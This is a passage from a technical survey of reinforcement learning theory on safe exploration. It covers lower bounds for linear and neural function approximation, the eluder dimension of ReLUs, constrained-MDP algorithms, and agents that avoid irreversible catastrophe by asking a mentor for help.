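For a language model, the linear bound is much better than the tabular one. Suppose that d = 4,000 features were enough to describe every text, and that replies were H = 1,000 tokens long. With a margin of 1, the bound on average loss would fall to 1 point per reply after about d⁵H⁸ = 10⁴² replies, compared with 10⁵⁰¹⁴ for a table. That is still far too many replies, and the bigger problem is that 4,000 features cannot describe every text.

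If transitions are linear in d features, the table of all transition probabilities has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of the same d rows. When a language model adds a token to a text, no other pair of text and token produces the same result. Each pair's row therefore has a single 1, in a column where every other row has a 0, so the table's rank equals the number of pairs. An exactly linear description then needs at least one feature per pair, as many as the table has rows. A maze with 100 reachable cells and predictable moves likewise needs at least 100 features.

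Jin and colleagues point out that their proof works under a weaker condition, which is that the *expected value* of the next state is linear in the features for every value function the algorithm might compute. A few features could meet this condition even in a huge world, but someone would have to show that they do.

The weaker assumption that only the *optimal* value function is linear is not enough for efficient learning, even though an agent that knew the function's d weights could act perfectly. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that some problems of this kind require a number of trials exponential in either d or H, even if the agent has a simulator that it can start from any state. The construction uses the fact that a space of d dimensions has room for exponentially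 many vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each action gets one such vector, and one of them, unknown to the agent, is the vector of correct weights. Trying any other action reveals almost nothing about which one it is.

In that construction, the best action is only very slightly better than the others at the end of an episode. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a clear gap between the best and second-best actions helps if the agent has a simulator, but not if it has to learn by acting. In the paper's example, each step ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least one half. The agent can identify the secret action only by happening to choose it or by surviving to the last step, and the chance of surviving 50 steps is less than one in 10¹⁴.

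Both results require an enormous number of actions. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) studied problems with only three actions and deterministic transitions, where the optimal values of states and of actions are both linear. A modest amount of data is enough in principle to find a good policy for these problems, but computing the policy from that data is hard. Kane and colleagues built a decision problem in which earning a high reward amounts to solving a version of the logic problem 3-SAT. If, as many computer scientists believe, 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, no algorithm can always find a good policy in time polynomial in d and H.

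These results concern reward, but they matter for safety because a safe agent that can't find a better policy may have to stay with its baseline indefinitely. They are worst-case results, so particular problems with linear optimal values may be easy. They show that a proof needs some further assumption about how the world behaves.

### What if the world is only nearly linear?

Jin and colleagues also analysed environments that are close to linear. They assume that some linear model gives the probability of any event after each transition to within ζ, and every reward to within ζ. Their algorithm still works with a larger confidence radius, but the average loss per episode can remain at about ζdH² however long the agent learns. With 10 features and 10 steps, a ζ of 0.01 allows a permanent loss of 10 per episode, the most an episode can lose.

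In practice, learning reward can tolerate more error. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) tested two related algorithms on a small problem, and both still performed reasonably well with ζ as high as 0.4. Average regret can stay low despite occasional errors, but a zero-violation theorem has to hold for every policy the agent runs.

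The proof of zero violation fails at the step that requires the pessimistic cost to be at least the true cost. The margin added for uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but the error from treating the environment as linear doesn't. Jin and colleagues' confidence radius has one term of order dH for chance and another of order ζH√(kd) for nonlinearity, where k is the number of episodes so far. The second term overtakes the first after about d/ζ² episodes. If OPSE-LCMDP made no allowance for nonlinearity, then with 10 features and a ζ of 0.01 its safety proof would stop holding after about 100,000 episodes. Its regret bound becomes informative only after about 10¹¹ episodes, and for the safety proof to hold that long, ζ would have to be about 0.00001.

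The designer could instead enlarge the cost surcharge in the same way, but would need to know an upper limit on ζ in advance. The surcharge would then never fall much below ζdH² per episode, so with a margin of 1, ζ would have to be below about 0.001. Otherwise even the baseline might never pass the pessimistic test, and the agent could repeat the baseline forever, safely but without learning anything.

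Such a limit is hard to establish because ζ is the worst error over all pairs, not an average. For example, if the robot's features don't distinguish an open doorway from a closed glass door, a linear model has to predict the same result for both. ζ is then at least 0.5, even if the building has only one such door.

Small approximation errors can also lead to larger losses. Weisz and colleagues describe earlier results for features that represent the values of all policies to within ε. With d features, an efficient planner can guarantee a loss of order √d × ε, but guaranteeing a loss of order ε can take exponentially many trials.

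### A guarantee for the final policy only

Some designers can accept violations during training, for example in a simulator, and need only the finished policy to be safe. Methods that adjust a penalty on cost don't necessarily ensure this, because their policies can oscillate. If the delivery robot alternated between the hall and the corridor, its average cost would be within the budget, but training could stop on a policy that uses the hall and exceeds the budget. A *last-iterate* guarantee applies to the final policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proved results of this kind for the tabular case and left function approximation open.

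*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) extends these guarantees to linear CMDPs. Its method damps the oscillation by rewarding randomness in the policy and discouraging large penalties. The method can handle several constraints and doesn't need a baseline, but it assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with a known margin ξ. The theorem bounds how far the final policy falls short on reward and on each constraint, but it doesn't rule out violations during learning.

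It also assumes that transitions, rewards and costs are exactly linear, and that a softmax over a fixed set of features can closely reproduce each policy update. If the softmax reproduces the updates with error e, the bound on the final policy's shortfall grows by about H^(5/3) e^(1/3) / ξ^(1/3), where H is the number of steps and ξ is the margin. With H = 10 and ξ = 1, an error of 0.001 adds about 4.6 to the bound, while the largest possible shortfall is 10. Even without this error, reaching a shortfall of about 1 with 10 features takes on the order of 10¹⁹ episodes, before constants and logarithms, and halving the shortfall takes 64 times as many.

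Tran and colleagues also prove a version without linearity. It replaces d with the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new inputs can still give results the learner did not predict. This version assumes that the designer's chosen class of functions contains the expected result of one step for *every* bounded function of the next state. They leave neural networks to future work.

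## Why do the proofs fail for neural networks?

The zero-violation proofs for tables and linear models require the agent's confidence set to contain the truth, which keeps the agent safe. The set must also shrink at inputs the agent has not yet tried, so that even the worst case there becomes acceptable and the agent can learn something new. A table meets this second requirement because the agent can eventually try every entry, and a linear model meets it by the elliptical potential argument.

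A designer could define the set for a neural network in the same way, as all settings of the weights that fit the observed costs to within some tolerance. If one of those settings reproduces the true costs, the safety half of the proof still works. But the shrinking fails, because a network can match every observation so far and still predict a very different cost at an untried input. The worst case there may stay bad almost indefinitely.

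### How often can a new input surprise the learner?

The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, measures this problem. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a slightly simplified version. Take a class of functions, a true function f* in that class and a precision ε. Then look for the longest list of inputs x₁, …, x_m such that for every x_i, the class contains a function f_i with

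|f_i(x_i) − f*(x_i)| > ε and Σ (f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j))² ≤ ε², summed over all j < i.

The function f_i nearly agrees with the true function f* on all the earlier inputs but clearly disagrees with it on the new input, x_i. A learner that had fitted all the earlier data could therefore still choose f_i and be clearly wrong at x_i. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such list across all choices of f* and all precisions of ε or coarser.

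Suppose the delivery robot can carry loads of 1 to 10 whole kilograms, and its axle breaks under every load at or above some unknown weight, or under none of them. This gives 11 possible cost functions, each equal to 0 below the breaking weight and 1 from there on. If the axle in fact never breaks and the robot tries 1 kilogram, then 2, and so on up to 10, each new load could still, as far as the robot knows, be the first to break it. That makes ten possible surprises, so the eluder dimension is 10, the most it can be with ten inputs. Trying 10 kilograms first would show in one trip that no load breaks the axle, but the eluder dimension is based on the worst order, and a cautious robot follows that order by starting with light loads.

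The eluder dimension of linear functions of d features is of order d ln(R/ε) when the weight vector has length at most R and the feature vectors have length at most 1. With R = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 100, that is about 300, ignoring constants. As in the elliptical potential argument, the learner can make large errors only on inputs in directions that earlier inputs barely covered. The logarithm arises because inputs with short feature vectors reveal the weights along a direction only gradually.

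Some function classes have a small eluder dimension even though no linear model with few features can represent them. Li and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which depend on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. For 100 bits, the eluder dimension is at most 100, but a linear model of the same functions needs more than 10¹⁵ features. Theorems based on the eluder dimension therefore cover more than linear models, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also cover neural networks.

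### One ReLU is enough to break the bound

A *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Li and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU with d inputs, whose weights and constant together have length at most R, the eluder dimension is at least

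(R / 4ε)^(d/2)

for any ε below R/4. With R = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 100, this is 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴. The unit has only 101 adjustable numbers, and without its cut-off at zero it would be a linear function with an eluder dimension of a few hundred.

The proof takes a large collection of input vectors of length 1, no two of which point in nearly the same direction. A 100-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of such vectors. For each vector u in the collection, some choice of weights makes the unit output ε at u and exactly zero at all the others. If the true function is zero everywhere, a learner that has tried every vector except u still can't rule out the function that is positive at u. The order of the trials doesn't matter here, unlike in the example where the learner could try the 10-kilogram load first.

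The proofs fail because a ReLU has zero slope when its weighted sum is negative. If the sum instead passes through a function whose slope always lies between two positive numbers, μ and L, the eluder dimension is at most about (L/μ)² times that of a linear model, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a ReLU, μ is zero, so this bound is infinite. When a ReLU outputs zero, that output gives very little information about its weights.

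The same unit is easy to learn from independent examples, since the error bound for a classifier with about 100 parameters is informative after 50,000 photographs. But that bound can be low even if the classifier is wrong in a tiny region that the source of the photographs almost never produces, while a zero-violation proof has to cover whichever inputs the agent chooses. For large networks, error bounds that count parameters fail too, partly because, like the safety proofs, they have to hold for every function the network could represent.

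A large eluder dimension does not by itself prove that learning is hard, because a different method of proof might not need it. But *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proves that learning is hard for a single ReLU. In its setting, an agent picks a vector of length at most 1 and receives a reward given by a ReLU with unknown weights. The regret of any algorithm grows at least like the smaller of the number of trials and e^(d/8), where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, e^(d/8) is about 270,000 for d = 100 and about 10²¹⁷ for d = 4,000. The figure for d = 100 is far below 10³⁴, but the growth with d is still exponential. The theorem concerns reward, so it would apply even to an agent with no safety limit.

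### When the safe set cannot grow

A safe agent may also be barred from making the most informative observations. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) analyses this problem for general classes of functions. In each round, an adversary sets the circumstances and the learner picks an action. The learner then sees its loss, between 0 and 1, and a noisy measurement of a constraint function f*. The action is safe if f* is at most 0. The learner knows a class of functions that contains f*, and some actions that are certain to be safe. Its actions do not affect later rounds, which makes the problem simpler than reinforcement learning.

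The algorithm keeps every function in the class that fits the measurements so far. From these it computes an *optimistic set*, the actions that are safe under at least one remaining function, and a *pessimistic set*, the actions that are safe under all of them. A standard online-learning method recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the algorithm converts it into one from the pessimistic set. For example, if actions are vectors and small ones are known to be safe, the algorithm can shorten the recommended vector until it is safe under every remaining function.

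Sridharan and Yoo proved that, with high probability, every action is safe and the regret after T rounds is at most

κ (αT + 20DQ/α) + regret of the online-learning method + √(T ln(1/δ)).

Here α is any precision, D is the eluder dimension at that precision, and Q is an upper bound on the total squared error of the learner's predictions of f*. The factor κ is the greatest extra loss the conversion can cause per unit of remaining uncertainty about the action the learner takes. If D and κ are moderate, setting α near 1/√T makes the bound grow roughly like √T.

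This result is useful for any class with a small eluder dimension and a workable conversion, but it is useless for even a single ReLU. With 100 inputs and α = 0.05, D is at least 9 × 10³⁴. Even if Q is only 1, the term 20DQ/α exceeds 3 × 10³⁷, and averaging it down to 0.05 per round takes more than 10³⁸ rounds.

A small eluder dimension isn't sufficient either. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that it can carry 1 kilogram. Repeating this doesn't rule out the axle breaking at 2 kilograms, so a robot that must never risk a breakage will carry 1 kilogram forever. If heavier loads earn more, it forgoes the same earnings on every trip, although the eluder dimension of this problem is only 10. Sridharan and Yoo give a linear example in which the only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Every linear function is zero at that point, so measuring there gives no information about f*.

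Their lower bound gives a general condition for this in problems with a fixed loss function and unchanging circumstances. Suppose that, whatever conversion the algorithm uses, the extra loss from caution keeps exceeding κ times the remaining uncertainty by a fixed average amount c. Then there is a set of safe actions that the learner cannot leave without risking an unsafe action. Even if it learns f* perfectly on that set, for every action outside, the class contains a function that agrees with f* on the whole set and makes that action unsafe. The best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by at least c, so any algorithm that stays safe in every round has regret of at least cT.

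For linear constraints, the learner only needs to know that every vector of length up to some b is safe. Its regret is then of order (d/b)√T, ignoring logarithms, so b plays a role similar to the safety margin of a baseline policy. With a neural network, the learner is more likely to get stuck in the region it knows is safe, because a flexible class will often contain a function that matches the true constraint throughout that region and exceeds the safety limit just outside it. Limiting the weights helps a little, because the function can then rise only gradually with distance. Much like the Mars rover, the learner can then certify only points near those it has measured, but it may have to explore 100 dimensions instead of two.

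The problem disappears if the designer accepts some violations. The learner can then follow the optimistic recommendations without conversion, and the sum of f* over all rounds is at most αT + 20DQ/α. But safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones in this sum, and for a ReLU the bound is as large as before.

### What practical methods prove, and what they assume

Researchers have nevertheless trained neural networks with few or no recorded safety violations. Three related algorithms show how. Each learns a model of how the system moves, in which the next state is f(s, a) plus random noise. The model gives a prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a). The safety proofs require the model to be *well calibrated*, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

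|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a)

for every state and action, throughout learning, with a suitable multiplier β. This is the requirement that the confidence set contains the truth.

To establish calibration, the proofs assume that f belongs to a class of regular functions called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. A formula called the kernel measures how similar any two inputs are, and a known number B limits how abruptly f can vary relative to that similarity. Under these assumptions and with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian process fitted to the data is well calibrated. The theorems also require at least one policy that is safe from the start.

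The first algorithm, ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), considers only policies whose expected cost is within the budget under every plausible model. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs the policy in this safe set with the most uncertain outcome, which reduces the uncertainty and expands the set. It then maximises reward. The theorem guarantees that every episode's expected cost stays within the budget and that the final policy is nearly the best one reachable by expanding the safe set in this way. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of episode length, and the exact algorithm is hard to implement when states and actions are continuous.

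*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which starts with a safe baseline policy and can hand control back to it during an episode. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the baseline. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline takes over. The estimate includes a penalty proportional to σ at every step, which avoids a search for the worst plausible model. Simulated practice episodes end whenever the baseline would have taken over, so the agent learns to avoid those situations when it can get more reward without the baseline.

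Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the whole confidence set with a finite number of random models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws these from a Gaussian process before learning starts and trims them as data arrive. A policy must meet a slightly reduced budget under all of them. The proof needs at least one model to lie within a distance ζ of the truth at every input, where

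ζ < (noise level × safety margin) / (√(number of state variables) × T² × highest cost per step)

and T is now the number of steps in an episode. With a noise level of 0.1, a margin of 1, four state variables, 100 steps and costs of at most 1, ζ must be below 0.000005. If the random models have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that one of them is this close in all four variables, even at a single input, is at most about 2.5 × 10⁻²². Having a 95% chance of drawing such a model would take at least 10²² draws. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical number can be large, and used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes.

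### How safe were they in experiments?

With Gaussian processes, the experiments come fairly close to the theory. ActSafe and SBSRL both learned to swing up a pendulum (two state variables) and a pole on a moving cart (four) without violating their constraints. Versions that used only the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty did violate them, which shows that accounting for uncertainty was necessary.

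For larger problems, all three switch to *ensembles*, groups of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and use the disagreement between the networks as σ. No theorem in these papers shows that the truth lies within the bounds this disagreement gives, and networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong outside it. Wendl and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model after training. This can match its uncertainty to its errors on the available data, but the definition of calibration covers every state and action, including untried ones.

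| Algorithm | Extra help at the start | Tests with neural networks | Violations in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | Simulated robot navigation from camera images | Far fewer than earlier methods, but not zero |
| SOOPER | A safe baseline from a simulator or stored data | Five simulated tasks with changed dynamics; cart and pole from 64 × 64 images; real race car | None reported |
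| SBSRL | A model and policy trained on stored data | Real race car with 45 measurements per observation | None reported |

As and colleagues included the unprotected steps because they considered it impractical to keep an agent safe when it starts with a randomly initialised network and no other knowledge. These steps made up less than 5% of the data. In harder tasks with sparse rewards, the algorithm exceeded the limit once after the unprotected steps ended.

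The remote-controlled race car in the other two papers made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its baseline and satisfied the constraint in all five repetitions. SBSRL also improved on its starting policy in three repetitions, and a version that used only the ensemble's average had higher costs. Disagreement between networks therefore seems to be a useful warning signal in practice. However, satisfying the constraint in five out of five runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of failure as high as 45% per run. The constraint also applies only to average cost, which SOOPER's experiments usually estimated from 128 trajectories.

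### Do worst-case dimensions matter for trained networks?

These experiments support a natural objection to the lower bounds. The eluder dimension covers every function a network could represent, including one that is zero almost everywhere and positive in one tiny region. Training may never produce such functions, so a theory that accounted for training might give much better guarantees.

Foster and colleagues show that the eluder dimension can greatly overstate the difficulty of a problem. For concave rewards, which curve downwards like a single hill, the eluder dimension is exponential in d, yet some algorithm achieves a regret of order d^2.5 √T over T trials, ignoring logarithms. Reversing the sign of the ReLU reward makes it concave, so the exponential lower bound no longer applies, although the eluder dimension of the class stays the same. Foster and colleagues also distinguish the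 difficulty of the worst problem in a class from that of a particular problem, which may be much easier.

However, the objection concerns the functions that training finds, while a safety proof needs a confidence set that contains the *true* cost function. If an environment has a small dangerous region and the agent has no data from it, training will probably produce a simple function that misses the danger, making the network confidently wrong. A tendency towards simple functions helps only if the environment is simple in the same way, and no analysis of training can establish that assumption about the environment.

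A similar proof for neural networks would have to define a smaller class of functions and give some reason to believe that the true costs belong to it. It would also have to show that functions in this class that agree on everything the agent has tried can't differ much elsewhere, and that the known safe set can grow. Finally, the algorithm would need a reliable way to find the worst function still in the confidence set. Even this last step is a hard optimisation problem, and practical methods use a few samples or a penalty instead.

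Smoothness alone would not make the class small enough. For rewards that change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, Foster and colleagues give a best possible regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) over T trials in d dimensions, so the average regret per trial shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)). Ignoring constants, reducing that average to 0.1 takes about 10⁵ trials in three dimensions and 10¹⁰² trials in 100 dimensions. A stronger assumption would be needed, for instance that only a few features of the input affect safety. If the network learns those features from past data, someone still has to show that they are the right ones for inputs the agent has never encountered, such as the closed glass door that looks like an open doorway.

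## Can asking for help replace dangerous exploration?

An agent with no safe region to start from may have to choose between actions it knows nothing about. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the agent can't reverse its choice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, it gets no reward with probability p in a world where that action is the bad one, and with probability 1 − p in a world where the second action is. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so every learner loses at least half of the available reward, on average, in one of the two worlds, however long it runs.

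Most learning theory assumes this problem away. The CMDP algorithms assume that the agent returns to the start after every episode. Other theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or they measure regret from whatever state the agent has already reached. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that last measure, because none of its remaining actions is better than another. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that algorithms with such guarantees for a general enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

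### The mentor model

People often ask for help when they face an unfamiliar and risky choice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a learning agent the same option. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor's action then takes effect. For example, the agent might read X-rays and decide whether to treat or ignore a spot, with a human doctor as the mentor.

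The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the regret compares the agent's product with the mentor's:

regret = ln( product of the mentor's payoffs ) − ln( product of the agent's payoffs )

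The agent never observes payoffs, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. As the number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor must go to zero.

Here the total regret must go to zero, not just the average regret per step. Suppose the mentor is always safe and the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps. The agent's average loss per step is tiny, but it has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe at some point.

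This model needs no safe baseline policy, no resets and no cost measurements. It does need a way to reuse advice, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

| μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The left-hand side is the extra risk of applying the mentor's advice for x′ to x. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, then treating a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor treated a 3 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

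### Why a mentor is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent makes Q queries on average over T steps, its worst-case regret is at least of order L√(T/(Q + 1)). This bound grows without limit if the fraction of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero as T increases.

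Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, T is a million, L is 1 and the agent may ask for help 10,000 times. The interval is divided into 100,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 5 in a million in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, and there it guesses wrong about half the time, or about 450,000 times in total. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but together they cause a catastrophe with a probability of about 68%, whereas the mentor would never have caused one.

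The mentor in this example follows a complicated rule that may switch between the two actions tens of thousands of times. The positive result excludes such mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. For example, rules of the form "treat every spot above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1. The inputs must also be *σ-smooth*, meaning that no region has more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. If the class meets the stricter condition of finite *Littlestone dimension*, the result holds without smoothness, even when an adversary chooses every input.

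### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard online learner that keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. It queries the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. At each step it draws a policy according to the weights and uses it to propose an action. The second part searches the stored advice for cases where the mentor chose that action. If the nearest such case is further than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

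Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and local generalization limits the risk of each mistake to L times the threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks for help about 100,000 times. The threshold is 0.0001, so the total regret is about 0.01L. For n-dimensional inputs, the regret over T steps is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)).

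This approach avoids the obstacle that blocked the zero-violation proofs for neural networks. With 100 inputs, the eluder dimension of a single ReLU can exceed 10³⁴, but the yes-or-no rules it can express by being on or off have a VC dimension of only 101. Because the agent can ask the mentor for help, it no longer has to rule out every harmful possibility at an input before acting there.

Computation remains a problem because Hedge has to update a separate weight for each policy in the approximation. With d = 10 and a precision of 0.0001, the bound on the number of policies is about 10⁵⁶.

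### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe might still achieve nothing else. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and each then follows its own trajectory. If the agent enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, regret therefore grows at every later step.

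The proof starts with any online learner that receives the correct answer after every step, then applies three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The first reduction gives the learner the answer at only about k random steps out of T, which raises its expected number of mistakes to at most T/k times the bound for k steps. The second adds the familiarity check, which limits the total risk to at most L times the threshold times the number of mistakes.

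The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never observes payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever μ is, and its guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose μ to represent transition probabilities. The guarantee then limits how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to be in any given set of states at any given step. If the catastrophe bound is R and rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in worse states lowers reward by at most R per step, or TR in total. Choosing worse actions in those states lowers total reward by at most another R. The regret in reward is therefore at most (T + 1)R, which grows more slowly than T as long as R goes to zero.

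### What each dimension costs

With suitable choices of k and the threshold, the theorem bounds total regret by a quantity of order

L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d ln T + 1/σ),

where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. Dividing by T gives an average regret per step that falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from the logarithm. The table shows how many steps it takes to reduce this average to 0.1, first with all constants and logarithms dropped, then with the factor ln T restored. The last column gives the number of queries the agent may have made by then, on the simpler estimate.

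| Dimensions n | Steps to reach 0.1 | Steps with the factor ln T | Mentor queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ | 10³ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁵ |
| 5 | 10¹² | 7 × 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 10²² | 4 × 10⁷⁰ | 10²¹ |

At one step per second, 10⁴ steps take less than three hours, while 10²² take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. The agent becomes self-sufficient just as slowly, because in every row it may still be asking for help on a tenth of its steps.

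The cause is the familiarity check. The threshold in each row is 0.01, and covering a line of length 1 at that spacing takes 100 pieces of advice, while covering a ten-dimensional cube takes 10²⁰. Irreversibility does not increase the exponent. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for infinite-state problems where every error is recoverable has the same exponent. They describe their own bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that an initial data set of mentor decisions could improve them considerably, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

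### Finite worlds and pessimistic agents

Earlier guarantees avoided this problem by assuming a finite number of states. Kosoy also assumes a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal action in every state. The agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. But it takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it has not discarded, the advisor might have taken that action too. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose.

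Kosoy's agent can therefore become better than its advisor, and its regret is measured against the best possible policy. However, the number of steps the agent must plan for grows with the sixth power of N. With 10 hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who acts optimally at least a tenth of the time, the agent must plan for about 3 × 10¹¹ steps to limit regret to a tenth of the maximum, even if the unspecified constant is 1 and nonfatal mistakes cause no loss.

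In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the agent ask for a different kind of help. It specifies a policy and requests a *rollout*, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. In a large class of problems with traps, regret grows like √T and the agent needs only about ln T steps of rollout. But the bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut and colleagues note that in the worst case both regret and rollouts grow in proportion to T.

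All these methods require someone who already avoids the catastrophe, but none requires a formula that defines it. Cohen and Hutter (2020) exploit this most fully in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent starts with a probability for each model in a countable set of world-models, which may include every computable one, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It then selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. If the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn model, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor acts instead.

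Let E be an event that has never happened, such as an explosion in a laboratory. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation made before E can count against this model, so its probability stays in a fixed ratio to that of the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the false model is always among those the agent considers, and causing E always looks worthless. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

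(1 − β) / (initial probability of the false model).

The designer doesn't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it. But if the false model starts with a probability of one in a trillion, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹⁴. Letting only the mentor act at first can raise these probabilities. In the long run the agent stops asking for help and earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, but Cohen and Hutter don't give a rate for this. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable in general.

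### Labels instead of advice

A supervisor could instead review the agent's situations afterwards. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) considers a cleaning robot whose owner answers questions between episodes about whether a given action is safe in a given state. Nobody helps during an episode, so the robot needs a policy already known to be safe, such as staying still.

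The SABRE algorithm keeps every candidate safety rule that agrees with the labels so far, and allows only policies that are safe under all of them. Within these limits, it rewards the robot for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree, and asks for labels there. After enough rounds, it optimises the real reward. If the true rule is among the candidates, the robot never takes an unsafe action, with certainty rather than high probability. The number of episodes grows at least like 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss of reward, but the number of labels grows only like a power of ln(1/ε). In a test with 21 underlying states and five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met.

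A yes-or-no label contains less information than a measured cost because it doesn't show when an action is only just safe. SABRE can certify an action only where all remaining rules agree, and its bound also assumes that disagreement shrinks steadily as labels accumulate. Linear rules can meet this condition, but with a flexible neural network the agent would probably get stuck with its known safe policy, just as it can with measured costs.

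### When are two texts close?

For a language model, the input might be a user's question and the action a reply. Local generalization then requires a measure of distance between questions under which a good reply to one question is nearly as safe for nearby questions. Counting changed characters doesn't work, because changing "50 kg" to "5 kg" in a question about a medicine's dose removes only one character, yet the right dose for a 50 kg person could kill a 5 kg infant.

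There is always some distance that makes the assumption true. For example, setting the distance between any two different texts to 1 satisfies it with L = 1, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. But then no new text is close to an old one, so the agent has to ask for help with every new text. A useful distance has to put many new texts near old ones without putting the infant near the adult.

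The natural candidate is the distance between a network's internal representations of the two texts. If the two dosage questions were 0.01 apart, and reusing the reply raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.9, L would be at least 90. The regret bound is proportional to L, and a single bad pair can determine L. Plaut and colleagues stress that the agent doesn't need to know L or construct the representation. It only has to compute the distance to the nearest stored case, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector, and it is not known whether the standard ones measure a distance that satisfies local generalization.

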